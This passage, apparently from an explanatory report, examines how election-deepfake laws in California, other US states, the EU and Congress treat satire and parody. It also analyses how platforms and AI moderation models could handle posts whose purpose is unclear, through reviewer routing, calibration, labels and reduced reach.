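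California had asked for the easier test that courts use for disclosure in political campaigns, which requires a rule to fit its purpose reasonably but not perfectly. In *Smith v. Helzer* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, used that test to let Alaska keep enforcing rules on disclosing political donors. Mendez thought the comparison failed because satire is creative work. A line explaining a joke might spoil it, which isn't a risk with a line naming an advertisement's funder.

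The final order protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a Californian who writes about politics online. It binds state officials, but not every private person whom AB 2839 allowed to sue. Another parodist could therefore still be sued in theory, although the ruling would be a strong defence.

California did not appeal, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026). The group represents some of the plaintiffs. The case now before the Ninth Circuit, No. 25-6138, is about the platform law.

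### A parody exemption without a label

AB 2655 applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. When a user reported a deceptive election fake, the platform had to respond within 36 hours and remove or label the fake within 72. The law defined deceptive content in nearly the same way as AB 2839, but it exempted satire and parody whether or not they had a label. It didn't define either term.

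This was better for satirists but more difficult for moderators. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) argues that platforms would have had to judge, post by post, whether the speaker was serious. Its examples range from a Republican Party video that used AI to imagine disasters in a second Biden term, and said so in its description, to a set of AI images of Donald Trump under arrest.

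A third example involved no AI. Kamala Harris's campaign account posted a five-second clip in which JD Vance says that Democrats attack Republicans as anti-union and "sometimes the shoe fits". The clip ends just before he adds "but not me and not Donald Trump". Every word is real, so a detector of synthetic voices would not flag it. A moderator would need the rest of the speech to see what was cut.

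California says platforms only had to act on posts that users reported, so X would not have had to review all of the roughly 170 billion posts it carries a year. But X received over 224 million reports in the first half of 2024, on all subjects worldwide. At least 866 people would count as candidates under the law in the 2026 elections, and a moderator can't know what each of them has really said. A California legislative committee had warned that such facts would often be "arcane" in local races.

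AB 2655 would have required platforms to find and remove "identical or substantially similar" copies of anything they had already taken down under the law, which would have made wrongful blocks more likely. If a platform removed a deceptive repost of the Harris video, the satire exemption could protect Kohls's matching original only if the platform also considered his title and account.

The other was that AB 2655 let people sue a platform for leaving a fake up, but not for wrongly removing a video. Suppose a reported parody is worth $10 to a platform and a lawsuit over it would cost $20,000 to defend. The platform would save money by removing the video whenever the chance of a lawsuit was above 1 in 2,000, even if the platform was almost certain that the video was parody.

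These objections come from companies and satirists who want the law struck down, and no court has yet ruled on how well the exemption would work. *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Spoto, 2025) reports that Mendez ruled against AB 2655 at an August 2025 hearing. He relied on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and did not decide the free-speech arguments.

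California appealed that September, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, and the plaintiffs filed their answers on 11 March 2026. The state argues that AB 2655 doesn't treat platforms as publishers because they must remove any post that meets the definition, which leaves them no editorial choice. X Corp. replies that somebody still has to decide whether a post meets the definition. X Corp. has the stronger argument on parody, because a platform told to remove everything except satire must still judge what counts as satire.

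On appeal, the Ninth Circuit could uphold the ruling under Section 230 alone, which would help platforms but leave open whether a state may require parodists to use a label.

### Hawaii, Montana and New Mexico

Other states have tried to regulate election deepfakes through disclaimers, and courts have rejected two of these laws in 2026. Hawaii's Act 191 restricted deceptive election media that lacked a disclaimer, but on 30 January a federal court ruled for The Babylon Bee and blocked the law. Alliance Defending Freedom cites the decision for the view, which Mendez shared, that counter-speech is a workable and less restrictive alternative.

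Montana's law also concerns disclaimers. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that Judge Susan Watters ruled in September for a political action committee, a group that raises and spends money on elections, after it was accused of breaking the law. As in California, the order protects only the plaintiffs, so the law still applies to everyone else.

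New Mexico's HB 182 requires disclaimers on political advertisements that contain deceptive AI-made media. Opponents challenged it in August 2026. The federal courts in California, Hawaii and Montana are all in the Ninth Circuit, but New Mexico is in a different circuit, so the judge there is free to disagree with all three courts.

A disclaimer rule is harder to automate than it looks, because software has to decide which videos need a disclaimer as well as search for one. If a law covers only media that would mislead a reasonable viewer, a video without a disclaimer may be a violation, or it may be a parody so obvious that the law doesn't apply.

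### The European Union's lighter label

The EU requires labels on satirical deepfakes but allows them to be less intrusive. Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, people and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. If the deepfake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, they must still disclose it, but in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work".

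This avoids the worst problem with AB 2839, because a satirist could use a small notice where a screen-filling one would plainly hamper the work. But the Act also requires disclosure by the viewer's first exposure to the content. A satirist who fooled the audience for a minute and revealed the joke in the credits would probably break that rule.

California required a notice that the content was satire or parody, while Article 50(4) requires only a label stating that the content was made with AI. A satirist and a deceiver could both use the AI label truthfully.

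The Act defines a deepfake partly as content that would falsely appear authentic to a person, yet an evidently satirical work seems unlikely to appear authentic to anyone. The satire rule probably avoids this contradiction because the deepfake only has to form part of the satirical work. A fake speech may look real on its own, even though the comedy programme around it is obviously a joke.

That makes the exception fragile, because anyone who cuts the speech out of the programme and posts it alone removes the evidence of satire. A moderation system would then have to find the original programme, or at least the account that first posted it.

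The Act does not define "evidently", so satirists must first interpret it themselves when choosing what kind of disclosure to add. National authorities can disagree with them, and the courts make the final decision. A breach of Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. A cautious broadcaster may therefore use a larger label than the law requires.

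A voluntary Code of Practice from June 2026 is meant to help companies meet the Act's marking and labelling duties. The code can standardise how people disclose AI content, but it can't bind a court deciding whether a particular work was evidently satirical.

Article 50(4) also probably doesn't cover reposts, which caused the most trouble with the Harris video. The duty falls on whoever uses the AI system, except people who use one for personal, non-professional purposes, and someone who only reposts another person's deepfake hasn't used the system to make it. AB 2839, by contrast, explicitly covered people who knowingly dropped the notice from a repost.

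### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give people a right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance. The 2025 version excludes replicas used for genuine commentary, criticism, satire or parody, whether or not they are labeled. Kohls would have a good argument that his imitation of Harris qualifies for this exclusion.

The platform could remove the replica before he could make that argument. A person who objected to a replica could send the platform a notice, and the platform would have to remove it quickly to keep its protection from liability. Some platforms would also have to use digital fingerprints to find and remove later copies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that a system like this would take down lawful speech, including parody.

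The objection is persuasive, for much the same reason as with AB 2655. The exclusion protects a parodist in court, but the platform decides first, and removal is its safer choice. The bill's penalties for knowingly sending false notices would deter some abuse, but a politician might sincerely believe that a cruel parody falls outside the exclusion. The fingerprints would also create the same risk for original parodies as AB 2655's duty to remove copies.

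### What software would have to detect

These rules turn on three kinds of fact, and most of them combine more than one.

| Rule | Label | Purpose | Viewer's likely belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2839 | A parody notice of the required size | Whether the work is satire or parody | Whether a reasonable person would think it authentic |
| AB 2655 | None needed for parody | Whether the work is satire or parody | Whether a reasonable person would think it authentic |
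| EU Article 50(4) | An AI disclosure | Whether the satire is evident | Whether the content would falsely seem authentic |
| NO FAKES Act | None needed for parody | Whether the use is genuine satire, parody or commentary | Mainly whether the replica is highly realistic |

A label is the easiest of these to check. Software can read the text in each frame, measure its height and compare it with the largest other text. But AB 2839 exempted a labelled work only if it really was satire or parody. A system that accepted every label would have let through a humourless fake that carried one, though few viewers would miss a label that filled the screen.

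AB 2839 also came close to making the video alone enough to decide whether it was deceptive. The law required the notice to be inside the video, and the court read the definition broadly enough to cover a parody that merely seemed authentic in some respect. On that reading, Kohls's title would not have protected him, and every copy of his file without a notice inside the video would have been classified the same way. A classifier could then be consistent without seeing the caption or the account, but only because the label Kohls had used did not count under the law.

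Even then, the classifier could not have identified who broke the law, because malice depended on what the poster knew, which the video does not show.

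## What to do when the context is missing

A moderation system that can't tell what a poster meant must still decide what to do with the post. Meta says it may remove content when the intention is unclear, whereas X says it may take no action on manipulated media it can't judge. A third option is abstention, in which the system allows the posts it is confident are harmless, blocks those it is confident are deceptive, and passes the rest to someone who can find out more.

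### Passing cases to a reviewer

In the earlier example, people posted one clip 1,000 times, and 270 of those postings had no parody label: 180 parodies and 90 deceptions. Suppose the platform allows the 730 labelled postings and sends the other 270 to human reviewers, who are right 90% of the time. The reviewers wrongly block 18 parodies and miss 9 deceptions, and another 10 deceptions get through because they carry a false parody label. That makes 37 mistakes, compared with 100 from allowing everything and 190 from blocking every unlabelled posting, but it takes 270 reviews.

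Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a review costs. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) compares the expected loss from each choice. For a post with probability p of being harmful, the loss in Yadav's main example is 5p for leaving it up, 1 − p for removing it, and a flat 0.5 for sending it to a reviewer. Leaving the post up is therefore best if p is below 10%, removing it is best if p is above 50%, and review is best in between. On these figures, a labelled posting, which has a 1.4% chance of being deceptive, should stay up, while an unlabelled one, which has a 33% chance, should go to a reviewer.

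Yadav's model assumes that the reviewer settles the matter. If reviewers make mistakes, the best choice can change.

| Policy for the 1,000 postings | Wrongful blocks | Missed deceptions | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| Block the unlabelled | 180 | 10 | 0 | 230 |
| Review the unlabelled, 90% right | 18 | 19 | 270 | 248 |
| Review the unlabelled, always right | 0 | 10 | 270 | 185 |

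When reviewers are right 90% of the time, blocking the unlabelled postings results in a slightly lower loss than reviewing them. Review becomes the better choice again if the loss assigned to each review is below about 0.43.

The 90% figure also holds only if reviewers have information the classifier lacked. A reviewer who saw only the unlabelled clip could do no better than call every posting parody, which would be right two-thirds of the time. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of Reddit's volunteer moderators, found that they leave their review queue to look for context. Most often they read the surrounding conversation. They also check the user's history, look up how the team handled similar cases, ask other moderators, and sometimes leave Reddit to verify a fact.

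Paid reviewers may not have time for this. According to *Content Moderation Futures*, spending extra time on an ambiguous post can hurt a moderator's performance metrics. The 90% figure may therefore be optimistic for convincing parodies.

The platform must also decide whether to leave the post up until it is reviewed. If a deceptive post gets half its views before a reviewer reaches it, even a perfect reviewer prevents only about half of the harm. If the platform hides the post until then, a topical joke may be stale by the time it returns.

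### Whether confidence identifies the doubtful cases

Abstention works only if the system is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Hu (2026) tested this in *Safety-Flag* by having six general-purpose language models decide whether to flag each of about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. About half the items were harmful. Hu measured each model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its answer.

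All six models were overconfident. Hu largely corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by a fixed number. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, the best number was about 6.2, which lowered a confidence of 99% to about 68%. The correction reduced each model's average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

But temperature scaling doesn't change which items a model is least sure about, so it can't help a platform choose what to review. The table shows each model's percentage error rate on the items left after Hu removed its least confident answers.

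| | Deciding everything | Without the least confident fifth | Without the least confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6 | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3 | 12.6 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5 | 13.7 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5 | 20.9 | 12.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2 | 29.0 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4 | 43.3 | 33.2 |

Abstention helped every model, but some more than others. Although OLMo-2-7B's confidence was among the closest to its accuracy even before the correction, it was wrong on a quarter of the answers it was surest about. More review doesn't always help either, since a reviewer who was right 90% of the time would make more than twice as many mistakes as Qwen2.5-32B on the half of the model's answers with the highest confidence.

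These are small, older models, and none of the seven benchmarks is about parody. Identical parodies and deceptions would be a harder test. A model that sees only the clip assigns the same confidence to every copy, so the platform would have to review all the copies or none. A model that also sees captions must detect when they don't make the purpose clear. Lu and colleagues tested this ability with their underdetermined cases.

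Reviewers can miss satire if a platform sends them only the comments a model is unsure about. Yadav tested a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities, using 142,658 web comments that several people had each rated for toxicity. The model's confidence was no better than chance at identifying the comments on which people disagreed most. It gave one comment, which it also rated as sarcastic, a 96% chance of being toxic, but only 30% of raters had called it toxic.

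Yadav found disputed comments more reliably by asking the model about six kinds of toxicity, such as insults and threats, and measuring how uncertain each answer was. This method scored 0.75, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.46 for the model's ordinary confidence. Questions about sarcasm, coded language and personal targets scored only 0.52, and the six-question method didn't work on a hate-speech dataset. The comments had no labels for satire, so the study can't show how many satirical ones either method would have found.

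In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) let the moderator answer that the evidence or the definition is inconclusive, besides "yes" and "no". If the evidence is inconclusive, as it would be for a fake advertisement without a caption, the post goes to a senior reviewer. If the definition is inconclusive, for example because the policy doesn't mention satire, the company is told to clarify the policy.

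They also trained a second model to predict when the moderator was wrong. For gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, this sent 148 of about 900 cases to reviewers, compared with 331 under the best simple confidence rule. They estimated that the cost fell from $132 to $38. However, their formula counts the saving from each error a reviewer catches twice. Counting it once gives a cost of roughly $120, little better than the $127 cost of never using reviewers. The method clearly reduced unnecessary reviews, but it may not have saved much money overall.

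### Responses milder than removal

If nobody can establish the purpose, the platform can choose a response that does less damage when it is wrong.

One option is to add a notice that is true of every copy, such as "The voice in this video is not Kamala Harris's". A classifier that sees only the clip can apply this notice correctly, because the notice is true whatever the reason for posting. Suppose the platform adds it to the 270 unlabelled postings, and that it halves the harm of a deception and does a parodist a tenth of the harm of a wrongful block. If c is again the harm of one missed deception, the total harm is 18 + 55c. That is lower than allowing everything or blocking the unlabelled postings when c is between 0.4 and 3.6. Above 3.6, blocking is better because the deceptions still do too much harm even with the notice.

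Meta began labelling AI-made and AI-altered content in May 2024 after a recommendation from its Oversight Board, which describes labelling as an alternative to removal. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) says that over 29 days in October 2024, users viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram, but clicked for more information on only 6 million and 13 million of them. A label should therefore give its main message without a click.

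Platforms can also limit how far a post spreads. Meta's *Q4 2022 Quarterly Update on the Oversight Board* (2023) lists demotion among the company's enforcement actions. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the Oversight Board thought in a decision about posts of South Africa's apartheid-era flag that Meta should demote the posts or stop recommending them, but not remove them.

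Limiting reach has a serious weakness as a permanent response to unclear purpose. If harm and benefit are both proportional to audience size, halving the reach of the 270 postings halves the harm from the deceptions but also halves the benefit of the parodies. The result is exactly halfway between allowing the postings and blocking them, so one of those choices is always at least as good. Limiting reach makes more sense for a few hours, while a reviewer looks for the missing context.

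A platform can easily ask the poster, who knows whether the video is parody. Meta has let users explain themselves in appeals since 2023, but only after removing their posts. A platform could ask earlier. Since a deceiver can lie, it could let the video stay up only if the poster accepts a prominent parody label, which would hurt a deceiver more than a parodist. Musk, who later said the Harris video was a joke, would have had little reason to refuse the label.

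The penalty for the account can be milder too. Since early 2025, Meta has let users who break certain rules for the first time avoid a strike by completing an educational exercise, according to the Oversight Board. This can keep the mistaken removal of a parody from counting against the satirist later, though it doesn't restore the parody.

### Changing what an AI model produces

An AI model can change content before anyone sees it. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes one example. The company trained its earlier models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on how harmful the request seemed. Starting with GPT-5, it has trained its models to give the most helpful answer that is still safe.

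OpenAI's example is a request for the electrical settings needed to ignite fireworks. The request could come from a display operator or someone building a bomb. GPT-5 withheld the settings but offered to draft a list of questions for equipment suppliers. OpenAI reports that the new training made its models safer and more helpful, and that their remaining unsafe answers were less severe.

None of the examples involves parody, but the approach could work there. If a user asks for a fake Harris advertisement without giving a purpose, the model could write more obviously absurd lines, put "parody" across the picture, or produce a recognisable impression instead of an exact copy of Harris's voice. The result would still be usable for an honest parodist but less convincing as a deception, so the model wouldn't need to determine the user's intent.

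A model that writes a script has access to the request but not to how the script is later used, and the user can crop out a parody label or cut the silliest lines. Absurdity throughout the script is harder to remove than a label, but it also changes the joke. A satirist who wanted the kind of deadpan imitation that The Onion defended would get broader comedy.

A model can also ask for the missing context before responding. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether language models recognise when they can't properly answer, counts asking for clarification as a good response to an unclear request. A deceiver would answer "yes" to "Is this a parody?", so it would be more useful to ask where the video will appear and how viewers will know it is a joke, although the model would still have no way to check the answers.

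Other rules can be applied without knowing the content's purpose. One of the prompts in Anthropic's *System Prompts* tells Claude to avoid persuasive content that attributes invented quotations to real public figures. Claude can apply this from the request alone, but a broad reading would rule out much political satire, including the Babylon Bee's story about Senator Hirono. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay on OpenAI's launch decisions, describes a list the company created to let people opt out of being depicted in generated images. Software can easily check such a list, but politicians can use the list to block satire as well as deception.

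### Written policies and worked examples

A company might try to avoid some of these doubtful cases by giving its moderator better instructions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compared two kinds of guidance on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Models received either a written policy or earlier moderation decisions on ten posts for each type of violation and ten safe posts.

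The written policy and the examples worked about equally well. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 score of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with examples, while Bluesky's own moderation scored 0.22. Only about 27 of these posts broke the rules, so the difference between 0.60 and 0.59 is negligible. But Gemma 4 took about 6.5 times as long with examples as with the full policy, and examples multiplied the cost by 2.7 for Gemini 3.5 and by 32 for GPT-5.6.

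A more detailed written policy roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged. In the same study, 95–96% of decisions stayed the same because most posts are harmless. If a model flags 80 posts in 1,000 and a more detailed policy cuts that to 40, only 4% of its decisions change. The models had been flagging too much, so a clearly written parody exception might also prevent some wrongful blocks.

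Typical violations of each rule worked best as examples. The violations most similar to the post under review worked much worse, because models then flagged too many posts. The violations most similar to a convincing parody are deceptions, so showing them to a model could make it more likely to block the parody. Pairs of identical clips, with the captions and accounts that distinguish them, would probably make better examples.

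Neither kind of guidance supplies missing context. In the study, each post was judged without the conversation around it, and a model can't recover a missing caption from a policy on how to use captions.

Adjusting a classifier's strictness doesn't supply the missing context either. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *FlexGuard* that existing moderators became less accurate when the required strictness changed, with one model's F1 score falling by 19%. Their model gives content a risk score from 0 to 100, and the company using it chooses the threshold. A company could set two thresholds and send content that scores between them to reviewers. But if the model scores only the text, a parody and an identical deception will still get the same score.

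### Deliberation, appeals and scale

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that a policy in a prompt can't replace the rest of moderation, in which moderators discuss hard cases, users appeal, and communities revise their rules as their norms change. If a model takes over, the moderators who knew the community lose their part in this process, and the community may start rewriting its rules to suit the model.

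They also point out that the model developer's instructions take priority over a platform's prompt, so a rule in that prompt may not be as firm as it looks. Because a model can't take responsibility for its decisions, they conclude that AI should only assist people or supplement their deliberation.

This argument is not based on an experiment, and better models may weaken its technical parts. Its case for deliberation is strong for parody. In the "Two Buttons" case, the Oversight Board's majority reached a more convincing reading of the meme than either of the two moderators who had reviewed it. *The Gray Area* cites research in which comments that moderators approved looked strikingly similar to comments they removed, so the wording alone may not explain such decisions.

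The main reply is that human review at scale would take far more labor and money than using a model. Reviewing each of X's roughly 170 billion posts a year for one minute would take about 1.6 million people, each working 1,800 hours a year. The model that Yadav tested costs $0.000025 per comment, so it could judge the same number of short comments for about $4.3 million. On a sample of 56 comments, Yadav found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between this model and 13 of 14 far more expensive ones, but a test that small could easily miss a real difference.

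Appeals can't all receive careful deliberation either. The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions.

The reply rules out having people review every post, but Neumann and colleagues don't ask for that. An automated system can handle the easy posts and help reviewers with the rest. However, it can pass on only a tiny share. Giving one in every thousand posts on X a one-minute review would still occupy nearly 1,600 people, and a minute is too short for the kind of discussion Neumann and colleagues have in mind.

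Platforms could save some of that time by reviewing a widely shared clip once. Reviewers could establish who made the Harris video, what its original title was and which parts are fake, and the platform could attach those facts to every copy. Moderators would then only have to work out why each person reposted it. A mistake in the shared record would affect every copy, as happened with the Colombian police cartoon. If an appeal over one copy succeeds, the platform should therefore reconsider them all.
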